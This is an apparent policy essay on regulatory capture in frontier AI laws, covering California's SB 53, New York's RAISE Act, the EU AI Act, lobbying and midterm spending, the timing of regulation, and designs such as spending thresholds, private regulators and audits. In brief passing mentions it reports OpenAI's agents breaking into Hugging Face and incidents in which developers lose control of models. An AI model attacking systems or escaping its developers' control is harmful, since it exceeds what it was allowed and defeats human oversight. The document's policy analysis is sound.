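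Newsom's veto message objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That objection supports a broader law, which would have been harder on entrants. Yet a year later he signed SB 53, whose main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The industry's opposition may explain the veto better than his stated reason does. But expert advice may also explain why he rejected one bill and signed the other. After the veto, a group of experts he had asked for advice recommended more transparency, and SB 53 is mainly a transparency law.

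SB 53 became weaker before it reached the governor. San Francisco Public Press (2026), a local news organisation that investigated the bill with a grant from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, reports that technology lobbyists complained about early versions to Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill. Late amendments then reduced the fines, narrowed whistleblower protection, relaxed the reporting duties and removed mandatory outside audits. For example, a developer whose model weights are stolen has to report the theft only if it leads to death or injury, which may be months later.

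Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying over SB 53 and was the only major AI company to support it publicly. Nobody outside the negotiations knows which company asked for which amendment. Wiener didn't answer a request for records of his contacts with industry, and the legislature refused to release them, as California law allows.

The higher revenue threshold that opponents won helped start-ups and mid-sized developers but not OpenAI or Google. If the largest companies were trying to burden their challengers, they failed on this point.

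### New York's late rewrite

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators quickly amend it. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the act with Assembly member Alex Bores, said her office insisted on California's approach. San Francisco Public Press estimates that the industry-friendly provisions in the amendment match California's text by about 95 percent.

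| Provision | Act as passed in 2025 | Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage | Cost of training models | Yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $30 million | $3 million |
| Release of unsafe models | Prohibited | No prohibition |
| Theft of model weights | Developer must report it | Developer must report it if it causes death or injury |

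Gounardes said he and Bores felt "a lot of pressure from the VC community" during the negotiations, and named Andreessen Horowitz. The American Innovators Network, a group the firm supports, spent more than $100,000 on online ads and sent New Yorkers text messages saying the act would destroy jobs. Two prominent opponents, the investor Ron Conway and Julie Samuels of the trade group Tech:NYC, helped Hochul raise campaign money in San Francisco.

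Supporters gave Hochul money too. In October, Bores co-hosted a fundraiser for her that attracted AI experts and software engineers and raised nearly $250,000. The act was also popular. Polls found 84 percent support, and 73 of the 79 letters legislators received were in favor. Donations alone therefore don't explain her decision, although the result was much closer to what opponents wanted.

The new coverage test suits venture capitalists well because, unlike a test based on training costs, it exempts well-funded start-ups with little revenue. We don't know whether Andreessen Horowitz asked for this change, but the firm would have had more reason to ask for it than an incumbent that wanted to keep start-ups out.

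Comparing a law with its first draft is an imperfect way to measure the effect of lobbying. Sponsors who expect to bargain may ask for more than they want, and a stricter bill might have ended in another veto. Gounardes described the deal as a pragmatic compromise and hopes to strengthen the law later. Lobbying can also make rules stricter. Advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, and without them California might have no frontier AI law. Illinois has since adopted the mandatory audits that California dropped, so a provision that lobbyists defeat in one state can still become law in another.

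The industry has failed to get Congress to block state AI laws. In *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's account of a Financial Times report, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute calls this a resounding defeat. But she also blames lobbying for the federal government's preference for informal signals over enforceable rules. Her claim is hard to test, because President Trump opposed strict regulation for reasons of his own.

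### The EU AI Act

Companies tried to narrow the European law while the EU was still writing it. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues described attempts to define the open-source exemption very broadly and to raise the compute threshold, so that fewer models would count as advanced. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments also argued that developers of general-purpose models should follow their own codes of conduct instead of binding rules.

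Mistral, a French start-up founded in 2023, was one of the most effective lobbyists on the EU AI Act. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, helped by pushing for a provision that would have exempted the company. But the final Act only partly exempted open-source developers, and Mistral will probably face the full obligations anyway, so its campaign achieved much less than it wanted.

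Mistral is a counterexample to the theory that entrants have no voice in politics. A government that wants a national champion may listen to a young company more readily than to Google. However, a founder who started a competing French company in 2026 would have had no say in the exemption.

Large companies still had far more access overall. In a count cited by Wei and colleagues, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI held by senior European Commission officials in 2023 were with industry. Some of those meetings were probably necessary, because officials had to learn how the models worked.

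The pressure continued after the Act became law. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis that found each draft of the code of practice for general-purpose models weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional. They also accuse the Commission of uncritically adopting the industry's call to "simplify" the Act. *MARLA* (2026), a paper on how regulators learn under the Act, lists the resulting regulation with a date of July 8, 2026. The Commission's original proposal would have delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and extended some relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones. As in the American states, the same package weakened the rules and eased the burden on many smaller companies.

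### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier. This total comes from POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), based on official disclosures. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) lists filings of $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, which add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference from the $7.5 million total to different accounting methods. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company.

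These are small sums for such companies. If Anthropic spent $2.11 million on federal lobbying every quarter, the annual total would be about 0.013 percent of its annualised revenue. Many other groups also lobby on AI. An OpenSecrets analysis in Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying* counted 774 organisations with lobbyists working on AI in 2025, about five times as many as in 2020. They included hospitals, banks and weapons manufacturers, many of which want to buy or sell AI and may have little interest in rules for frontier developers.

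Much more money went into the November 2026 elections through two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns but can't give directly to candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its donors include Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that the money not be used for elections.

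NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and that 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided at publication. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Its biggest bet in the general election, Republican senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, lost, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

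The most expensive contest between the two networks was Bores's Democratic primary for Congress in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. If elections worked like Tullock's lottery, Public First would have had a 65 percent chance of winning, but Bores lost. Other legislators may conclude that sponsoring an AI safety law is politically dangerous, even with rich allies.

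But the victory also hurt Leading the Future. Brockman cancelled a further $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested, and Conway said he wouldn't give again. Sledge calculated from federal election records that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. By then, ties to the AI industry had become a liability. In exit polls, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

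It is too early to know how this money will affect legislation. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then backed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Still, opponents of regulation have an easier task in Congress, because 41 senators can normally block a bill, while supporters need 60 senators, the House and the president.

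Established developers were on both sides of these elections, so it is hard to see the campaign as their effort to shut out new ones. OpenAI's president was allied with a start-up investor, and OpenAI's closest competitor supported their main opponents. If anything, these established developers spent money trying to defeat each other's preferred rules.

### How a weaker law can still keep rivals out

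A large company could weaken a law and still use it as protection against new competitors. It could lobby to remove the duties that cost it the most and accept cheaper ones that would be a serious expense for an entrant.

Suppose a bill requires every developer to spend 1 percent of its revenue on safety research and another $2 million on paperwork (the figures are invented). An incumbent with $20 billion in revenue would pay $202 million, and an entrant with $100 million would pay $3 million. After lobbying, legislators drop the research requirement and increase the paperwork, so that every developer pays $10 million. Total spending by the two companies falls from $205 million to $20 million. The incumbent saves $192 million, but the entrant pays $7 million more, for a total equal to a tenth of its revenue.

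The public loses in this example because developers do less safety research and the entrant may give up. The incumbent could also call the result a reasonable compromise, since it agreed to five times as much paperwork as the original bill required.

A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want its existing practices written into law for similar reasons. SB 53 could be an example, because the leading developers already had safety frameworks of the kind it requires. But its revenue threshold exempts most entrants from that requirement, so the strategy could hinder only companies that were already large.

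There is no good evidence yet that an incumbent deliberately traded away strict duties and kept the ones that would hurt entrants. This strategy is more plausible in the EU, where even small providers have some duties and critics say that negotiators diluted the code's protections against more serious harms. But Mistral lobbied for weaker rules as hard as anyone.

### Telling capture from compromise

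A law can give a company what it wanted without being captured. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter for this point, and it applies to all the bills described here. To show capture, a critic would need evidence that the industry caused a change and that the change left the public worse off.

Letters and dated drafts would be the best evidence of influence. If a company's lawyer had sent Wiener the clause on stolen weights a week before it appeared in SB 53, its origin would be clear. If a safety group or the attorney general's office had suggested the clause first, the case for capture would be much weaker. California has refused to release the correspondence, so both remain possible. New York doesn't disclose its governor's negotiations over amendments either.

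Researchers could use real incidents to test whether amending the RAISE Act did harm. They could list known cases from 2026, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and count how many the original act would have required developers to report but the amended version would not. If there were many, and regulators could have used an early warning to prevent damage, the amendment did harm. If the extra reports would have been mostly trivial, Hochul's changes may only have reduced paperwork.

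The lower fines probably matter less. The maximum for a first violation fell by 90 percent. This is a large change for a company with $500 million in revenue, whose maximum fine fell from 2 percent of revenue to 0.2 percent. For a company with $20 billion, it fell from 0.05 percent to 0.005 percent, and the cut probably won't greatly change how developers of that size behave.

It would also help to know what reasons officials gave and whether they applied them consistently. An exemption for all small developers has an obvious public justification, even if investors lobbied for it, but an exemption that only one company could use would need a much better explanation. The California Department of Technology will soon make its first recommendations on which developers SB 53 should cover, which will provide a new case. If the department shows that an exempt company's models are dangerous, and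 legislators refuse to act after heavy lobbying without disputing the evidence, their refusal would be hard to call an ordinary compromise.

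## Is the risk of capture a reason to regulate early or to wait?

The risk of capture can be a reason to regulate AI early or to wait. Organised groups may win favourable terms in an early law that is then hard to repeal. But if legislators wait, AI companies may become powerful enough to block any law they dislike.

### The case for waiting

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), Maxwell Tabarrok argues that even people who fear AI shouldn't want governments to control it. Politicians have little to gain from preventing a global catastrophe, since most of the losses would fall on other countries or come after the next election. They have more to gain from helping small, organised groups and from building weapons. Governments raced to build nuclear bombs but restricted civilian nuclear power. Tabarrok expects AI regulation to follow the same pattern, slowing private companies while armies and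 police forces press ahead.

At the 2023 Senate hearing where Sam Altman proposed licensing, senators asked about royalties for local news and for the country singer Garth Brooks. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's warning that superhuman AI could threaten human existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Tabarrok concludes that campaigners can alarm politicians and still get laws that serve other purposes.

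His main precedent is the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes US federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before approving it. According to Tabarrok, the act has exemptions for oil, gas and highways but not for solar power, wind farms or high-speed rail. Environmental campaigners won the act, but it now delays projects that many of them want, and its paperwork is harder on a young energy company than on Shell.

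The comparison is strongest as an argument against licensing, which also makes people wait for permission. It is less relevant to the state AI laws, which mostly require companies to publish and report information. Tabarrok also thought no government would consider regulating misalignment, in which an AI acts against human interests on its own. California now requires developers to report some incidents in which they lose control of a model, so politicians have been more willing to address that danger than he expected.

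The physicist and former US energy official Steven Koonin argues in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that limits on developing AI would fail even if politicians had good motives. In his view, inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant but would struggle to tell a data centre training a dangerous model from one forecasting the weather. Countries that kept to a limit would lose military power to those that cheated. Restraint would also delay better medicines and crops, so doctors and farmers would join AI companies in opposing it.

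Koonin makes building powerful AI in secret sound too easy. He writes that a credit card and a cloud account are enough, and his example is a model with 70 billion parameters. Training that model on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × 7 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, about a sixteenth of the threshold in the state laws. Even a training run of that size would cost roughly $8 million to $35 million at the chip prices used earlier. His argument is strong against a worldwide limit, but much weaker against a law for the five to ten developers that American states already cover.

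In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues against the related belief that a country becomes more secure by removing safeguards to win the AI race. Koonin would keep some safeguards. He opposes making developers get approval before release, but wants them to keep detailed safety records that a government office can inspect.

Early rules can also aim at the wrong target. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and that personal computers soon made it mostly irrelevant. They think the $100 million training-cost threshold in California's SB 1047 would have been out of date within months. The Chinese developer DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its leading reasoning model, R1.

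### Why a bad rule can last

A mistaken rule would matter less if legislators could easily repeal it. In *Policy Persistence*, Coate and Morris (1995) argue that repeal is often difficult because companies invest in order to benefit from a policy, and then have more to lose if it is repealed. The usual explanation is that the people who benefit from a policy organise to defend it, but this doesn't show why having the policy once makes it more likely later, since people who can organise to keep a policy could also have organised to get it in the first place.

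Suppose a consulting firm makes $50 million from its ordinary work. If a law required AI audits, the firm could make $70 million from auditing instead, but switching in either direction would cost it $15 million. Before the law exists, passing it is worth 70 − 15 − 50 = $5 million to the firm. Once the firm has switched, repeal would leave it with 50 − 15 = $35 million instead of $70 million, so keeping the law is worth $35 million. If successful lobbying costs $20 million, the firm would lobby to keep the law even though it would not have lobbied to pass it.

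The difference between the two amounts is always twice the cost of switching, so rules that require large investments should last longest. In the full model, politicians also become cheaper to persuade, because repeal would now force the firm to spend money on switching back. But Coate and Morris assume that only the firm can lobby. In their model, a wasteful policy would not survive if the people who pay for it were also organised.

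Gordon Tullock had described a similar problem in 1975 as the "transitional gains trap". McKenzie, an economist who wrote a textbook with Tullock, illustrates it with the US tax deduction for mortgage interest. The deduction pushed up house prices, so existing owners gained, while later buyers paid for the tax benefit upfront through the higher prices. These buyers got no windfall, but they would lose money if Congress ended the deduction.

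An AI licence could have the same effect. If it protected a developer from competition and brought in an extra $100 million a year, investors who wanted a 10 percent return would pay $1 billion more for the company. They would then earn only an ordinary return, yet abolishing the licence would cost them $1 billion, and they could fairly say they had done nothing wrong. Such rules don't always last, but Congress took forty years to end the airline board's control over routes.

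Waiting to regulate can also create opponents of change, because companies can build their business around the absence of a rule. A developer that has signed long contracts for computing power, expecting to release models whenever it likes, has more reason to fight a new law than it had before it signed.

### The race against a growing industry

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes the regulation of a new technology as a race in which policymakers try to learn which rules it needs before the companies that make it turn into an interest group. His chapter is a verbal argument and doesn't test the idea with data.

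At first, nobody knows the best rule. Laboratory tests can reveal only some of a technology's effects on society, so policymakers learn mostly by watching people use it, which requires the industry to grow. Growth also gives the industry political power, because it brings money and employees who vote. That power is greater if the public likes the industry's message and its supporters live in the right electoral districts. By the time policymakers know which rule they want, the industry may be able to block it. Callander's example is cryptocurrency, whose companies used their enormous market values to become the largest political contributors in the 2024 US elections.

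On these assumptions, simply slowing the industry may not help. Suppose policymakers will understand AI's risks once the companies earn $400 billion a year, but the companies will be able to block any law once they earn $300 billion (again, the figures are invented). Slower growth delays both events without changing their order. Policymakers can pass a law in time only if they find a quicker way to learn about the risks, or if the companies get less political power from each dollar they earn.

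Callander also expects the first companies in a market to use their political power against later ones. If an entrant with a different technical approach is about to overtake them, they can lobby for standards that favour their own approach. Entrants therefore have a reason to copy the incumbents, and better approaches may go unexplored. An early standard could cause the same problem if incumbents helped to write it.

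*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who made a broader version of this point in 1980. He argued that people have the most freedom to shape a technology when they first introduce it, because equipment, investment and habit soon fix their early choices in place.

Callander mainly advises weakening the link between market power and political power. Congress could create an agency just for AI. Changing the agency's powers would usually take 60 votes in the Senate, which would give it some protection from political pressure. He asks how different finance might look if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the abuses of the 2000s instead of after them. A smaller step would be to decide now which existing agency is in charge, so that companies can't seek out a friendly one.

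He also suggests keeping the richest parts of the industry in separate companies from the parts that employ many people and are popular with the public. If the industry were divided this way, companies might lobby against each other and tell policymakers things they would otherwise keep secret.

A new agency is a risky remedy because the industry could capture it, as Callander accepts. The Senate rule that protects a good agency from its opponents would also protect a captured one from reform. The rule would have the same effect on the AI office in Ball's scenario.

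The industry doesn't seem to have captured the regulatory process yet. Three states have passed frontier AI laws. Leaders of rival developers funded opposing campaigns in the 2026 elections, which is close to the divided industry that Callander hopes for.

### If a crisis comes first

Legislators who wait may have to decide in a hurry. Winter and Bullock argue that a government caught unprepared by a dangerous AI model could regulate too harshly, or harm the industry without helping the public. The reader who disagreed with Ball about SB 1047 feared that a scandal over AI in schools could have a similar effect. The June export controls on Anthropic's models are the best real example of a government improvising. Bullock objects that the government used powers not designed for AI and gave the company no due process, which he considers a serious problem even if the danger was real.

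Bullock argues that the federal government should start preparing before it knows when a crisis will come or whether it will need to regulate. AI could cause very serious national security problems within ten years, and possibly within two. Serious regulation might then be necessary, and he thinks only the federal government has the resources and the constitutional position to carry it out. It can't build the necessary skill in days or months.

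Hiring is probably the hardest part of building government capacity to oversee AI, because private companies can pay experts many times what a government agency can. Winter and Bullock add that secure testing facilities and well-designed legal powers take years to set up. Britain's AI Security Institute has roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, but Winter and Bullock think even Britain spends far too little.

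This is a good argument for hiring experts early, but it doesn't show that strict rules should come early too. Skilled staff could also make it easier for officials to intervene when they shouldn't. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that powers to collect information or test models are hard to abuse. But the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows that elected politicians and their appointees can misuse power themselves, a danger that led Winter and Bullock to leave wider emergency powers off their list.

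### How dangerous is AI?

The choice between acting early and waiting depends heavily on the size of the danger. In a comment on Tabarrok's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, complained that people who want regulation already know it often goes wrong, but want to try it anyway because they expect unregulated artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be even worse. AGI here means AI that is about as capable as people at most tasks. Kokotajlo recalled telling friends that capture was the most likely outcome, and he compared regulation to operating on a patient who will probably die without surgery.

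Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that he had seen little serious writing on how capture could make human extinction more likely. (One exception is *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a set of very short stories about regulation that backfires.) Ngo thought the sweeping rules that the most worried people want could themselves cause a catastrophe, either by leading to totalitarian government or by putting AI safety in the hands of officials who were worse at it than the companies.

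Two people can agree completely about how badly governments behave and still disagree about strict regulation, because they estimate the existing risk of catastrophe differently. Suppose regulation would halve that risk but add a new 10 percent risk of its own. Someone who puts the existing risk at 80 percent should support it, because the total falls to 50 percent, while someone who puts it at 10 percent should oppose it, because the total rises to 15 percent.

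Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, was concerned about people who would die while waiting for AI to improve medicine. About 0.7 percent of people die each year, so he argued that a one-year pause would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.7 percentage points to be worth it for people now alive. This assumes that AI would otherwise have prevented every death in that year, so the required reduction is probably smaller. Kokotajlo thought a pause just before AGI would reduce the risk by at least ten percentage points. Barnett put the total risk at not much more than 10 percent, so he doubted that any policy could reduce it by that much.

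A commenter called cousin_it asked why anyone who thinks governments are short-sighted would trust companies, which care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that owners care about the future because it affects what they can sell their property for. A retiring farmer who ruins the soil will get less for the farm. This argument works for damage to the farm itself, but shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so the share price wouldn't reflect most of the harm from a catastrophe that killed millions.

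The legal scholar Peter Salib is sceptical of AI regulation in general, but thinks people who expect large disasters should accept an imperfect bill. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025), he is puzzled by writers who agree that AI could soon kill thousands or millions of people and support targeted rules in principle, but oppose the targeted bill actually proposed.

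### Comparing the costs

Suppose legislators can pass a rule now or wait five years (all these figures are invented). The early rule has a 40 percent chance of capture, which would cost the public $50 billion through higher prices and weaker competition. A serious AI accident would cost $1 trillion, and the rule would reduce its probability from 5 percent to 3 percent. If legislators wait, there is also a 50 percent chance that a scare leads to a rushed law costing $30 billion. The early rule would prevent this. The expected costs are

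early rule: 0.4 × 50 + 0.03 × 1,000 = $50 billion

waiting: 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 30 = $65 billion.

The early rule is the better choice here despite its high risk of capture, but a change in one assumption can reverse the answer.

| Changed assumption | Expected cost of early rule | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 billion | $65 billion |
| An accident costs only $100 billion | $23 billion | $20 billion |
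| Capture is certain | $80 billion | $65 billion |
| The early rule reduces the accident risk only to 4.8 percent | $68 billion | $65 billion |
| The early rule raises the accident risk to 6 percent, as Ngo might fear | $80 billion | $65 billion |
| The early rule doesn't prevent a rushed law | $65 billion | $65 billion |

The answer depends most on how much the early rule reduces the risk of an accident. The chance of capture could rise to 70 percent before waiting became cheaper, but the early rule loses its advantage if it reduces the accident risk by less than half a percentage point. Capture might also eliminate the rule's safety benefit, but even if the accident risk then stayed at 5 percent, the early rule would cost $58 billion, still less than waiting.

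These figures leave out the main benefit of waiting, which is that legislators might learn to write a better rule. Suppose that in five years they would know how to write one that saves another $30 billion. Since acting early saves $15 billion, waiting would be cheaper only if the better rule had more than a 50 percent chance of passing. If Callander is right, that chance shrinks as the industry grows.

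### Learning before setting limits

Economists' conclusions about how fast to adopt a risky technology depend on how they think people learn about it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) finds that adoption should start slowly and speed up as society learns about the risks. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) shows that if regulators learn only from real use, faster adoption is often better because it reveals the harms sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if people can stop using the technology once they discover a problem, but Callander argues that a powerful industry may prevent them from stopping.

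Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. They recommend an upper limit on how far a company can scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as new information arrives. Under their assumptions, no other policy has a better worst case when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or how far the company's interests differ from the public's. The regulator would also have no reason to abandon the policy later.

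But their regulator wants whatever is best for society. A real regulator would face lobbying over every change to the limit, and the mathematical guarantee doesn't hold if it gives in. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that regulators decide whether a model needs a controlled trial, then use the results to release or withdraw it. This also requires a regulator that can still refuse or withdraw a model when companies lobby against it.

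A more modest option is to collect information and hire experts now, and postpone strict limits until there is better evidence that they are needed. Winter and Bullock call this "radical optionality". They would have governments spend almost without limit on testing and staff, and require companies to report on their models, accept audits and protect whistleblowers. Under Kokotajlo's minimum proposal, which is similar, developers would tell the public what their internal models can do, which goals the models are supposed to have, and why anyone should believe the models have those goals. Koonin's safety records would serve much the same purpose, although he is far more sceptical of regulating AI development.

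In the invented comparison, suppose this approach costs $1 billion, reduces the accident risk to 4.5 percent and halves the chance of a rushed law. Its expected cost is 1 + 45 + 7.5 = $53.5 billion, which is much lower than for waiting and slightly higher than for the early rule. If the early rule's chance of capture is above 47 percent, this approach has the lowest expected cost of the three. Reporting rules should also be fairly easy to repeal, because developers don't have to rebuild their business to fill in a report, though auditors might fight repeal to keep the work.

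Winter and Bullock probably understate the burden of a reporting rule proposed under President Biden. They describe it as requiring about five companies to send one email each every few months, which is far less work than the Commerce Department expected. But even the cost the department estimated would be tiny for companies of this size.

The bigger weakness is that legislators could learn exactly which rule they need and then lose the vote to a richer industry. Winter and Bullock mention one solution, a conditional rule that legislators pass now but that takes effect only if a specified event occurs, such as a model showing dangerous abilities in a test. Legislators would then need to win the vote only once, while the industry was weaker. Companies would still lobby over the wording of the trigger, and later over whether the event had happened.

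Preparation also takes time that governments may not have. Winter and Bullock published their essay in April 2026, and by July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. If the next such attack does serious damage before the government has hired its experts, legislators will have to either rush a law or go without one.

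## Which ways of regulating leave less room for capture?

Legislators can regulate frontier AI in ways that give companies less to gain from influencing the regulation. Some designs mainly protect new entrants, while others make it harder for large developers to weaken the rules. Most also create new targets for lobbying.

### Covering companies by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for an entity-based threshold. It would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is an illustration, and a legislature could choose another amount or count only spending on computing.

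A high spending threshold directly protects small entrants. MiniMax, the Chinese developer, could spend several times its $141 million computing bill on research and still fall well below a $1 billion threshold. Unlike the revenue test in the state laws, a spending threshold would also cover a rich laboratory that sells nothing.

Regulating companies instead of models would also leave lobbyists fewer definitions to fight over. A law that applies to models has to define when an updated model counts as a new one and which computation counts towards its training. Under a company-based law, a developer could report at regular intervals on everything it trains or uses. Those reports could cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as a stolen training method, a saboteur on the staff, or hundreds of small models working together.

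A threshold based on dangerous abilities would be more precise, but it would give developers a reason not to look for them.

A company might try to escape a spending threshold by splitting its research among several subsidiaries. Banking regulators already deal with this by counting companies under common control together, and the trick would be easy to spot in such a small industry. A worse problem is that a cheap model from a developer below the threshold might one day help someone build a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this.

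A short list of covered companies could make capture easier. Mancur Olson's argument implies that five companies can organise much more easily than fifty. Officials who deal with the same five compliance departments every week may also come to share their views. But the five richest developers would be just as powerful under a law that covered fifty, and the other forty-five would then have their own reasons to fight it.

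Companies above the threshold can still lobby to weaken their own duties, but to burden a small challenger they would have to persuade legislators to lower the threshold. Reporters and rivals would notice a change in a dollar figure much sooner than a change in a testing method. Legislators would have to raise the figure from time to time as the cost of competing at the frontier grows. Otherwise, a serious challenger might pass $1 billion in research spending before it had earned much.

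### Competing private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that a government decide what result it wants and license several private organisations to achieve it, instead of writing technical rules itself. AI companies would have to hire one of these private regulators, which would write its own rules, test its clients and fine those that broke the rules. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would have to hire such a regulator, though he and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield first published the idea in 2019, before Anthropic existed.

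The proposal's main example is biological weapons. A government expert group would license testing companies whose methods gave high confidence that a model could not help terrorists make certain toxins. By a set date, every developer of a frontier model, open or closed, would need a contract with one of these companies. The expert group would keep checking the companies' methods and could suspend their licences.

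If a country has one regulator, an incumbent that gets its own expensive testing method into the rules imposes that method on everyone. With several regulators, a start-up could choose one that reached the required result more cheaply. The government would set the required level of safety, so the regulators would compete on price and convenience instead. Hadfield and Clark also expect rival regulators to report one another's cheating. In a large market, officials might have to supervise five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

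The weakness is that the regulator's income comes from the companies it regulates. Suppose a private regulator has n clients that all pay the same fee, and one of them fails a test. If the regulator reports the failure, that client leaves and n − 1 fees remain. If it hides the failure, it keeps the client, but there is a probability p that the government finds out and revokes its licence, which costs it every client. Cheating therefore leaves n(1 − p) fees on average, and honesty pays only if

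p > 1/n.

A detection rate just above 10 percent is enough to deter cheating when a regulator has ten clients. But if eight frontier developers divided themselves equally among four regulators, each regulator would have two clients, and the government would have to catch more than half of all cheating. Adding regulators raises the required rate because each has fewer clients to lose. The calculation leaves out conscience and reputation, but it suggests the idea suits the large market for AI products better than the small group of frontier developers. Hadfield and Clark accept that competition would fail if only two or three companies built a particular type of AI.

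Private or delegated oversight failed in two earlier cases. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies had no formal government supervision and were largely safe from lawsuits over their mistakes. Before the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration had far too little money to supervise the safety work it had left to Boeing. Private regulators would reduce the government's work, but officials would still need enough money and independence to shut down a bad regulator.

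### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Ball proposes a voluntary version. A government commission would license private bodies, which would certify developers that met their safety standards and audit them every year. Victims could not sue a certified developer for damage that a user caused by misusing its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that California will soon begin to designate and oversee independent organisations that verify AI risks.

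Ball's commission would have much less power than the "legal chokepoint" he fears. It could judge whether a private body had the technical ability to do its work, but it would have no general power to write rules, so a teachers' union that wanted to slow down AI tutors would gain little by lobbying it. To keep the private bodies independent, Ball suggests limiting the share of their staff who come from the industry and keeping recent AI company employees off their boards.

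Developers might choose the most lenient body. To discourage this, Ball proposes that if the commission revokes a body's licence, every developer that the body certified loses its legal protection. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a body known to be lax. He calls this a blunt instrument, and it may be too blunt to use. If one body had certified the three largest developers, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits at once, and all three would lobby against the revocation. A careful start-up could also lose its protection because of another company's mistake.

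The protection from liability is worth more to large developers than to start-ups. In the earlier liability example, the expected loss was $10 million a year for a large developer but only $500,000 for a start-up. If certification costs $2 million a year, only the large developer will buy it. This harms the start-up only if hospitals and banks refuse to buy from uncertified suppliers, which would turn a voluntary certificate into a barrier to entry. Ball hopes that specialised bodies would serve start-ups and open-weight developers, perhaps more cheaply.

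Victims would have to bear some losses themselves, because they could no longer recover them from a certified developer that had merely been careless. Ball offers two milder versions. The law could protect developers only up to a limit, such as $500 million in property damage, or it could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care and let victims try to prove otherwise. The second version would probably do more to keep developers careful, because a victim with good evidence could still win.

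### Auditors and the companies that pay them

In Illinois, large developers will choose and pay their own auditors. The law requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and follow generally accepted standards, but Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes current methods of testing models for dangerous behaviour as largely ad hoc. Bullock expects that only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit would discourage companies from hiring an auditor that approves everything. An Illinois auditor therefore faces the same temptation as the private regulator with two clients, but has no licence that can be revoked.

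Under the draft Great American AI Act, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license auditors and could revoke their licences. It would also set minimum requirements for audits and write rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing who funds an auditor. But established auditing firms could lobby for licensing qualifications that new firms lack.

Bullock finds a more basic gap in the draft, which leaves unclear what happens when an auditor concludes that a developer's safety measures are inadequate. A developer that hired a licensed auditor and handed over its records might be free to ignore the findings, in which case the audit would cost money and prevent very little. Employees could draw attention to a bad audit, but the draft protects only those who report a violation of federal law. An employee who warned officials about something dangerous but legal could still lose their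 job. The office of Representative Trahan, one of the draft's sponsors, has signalled it may fix both problems.

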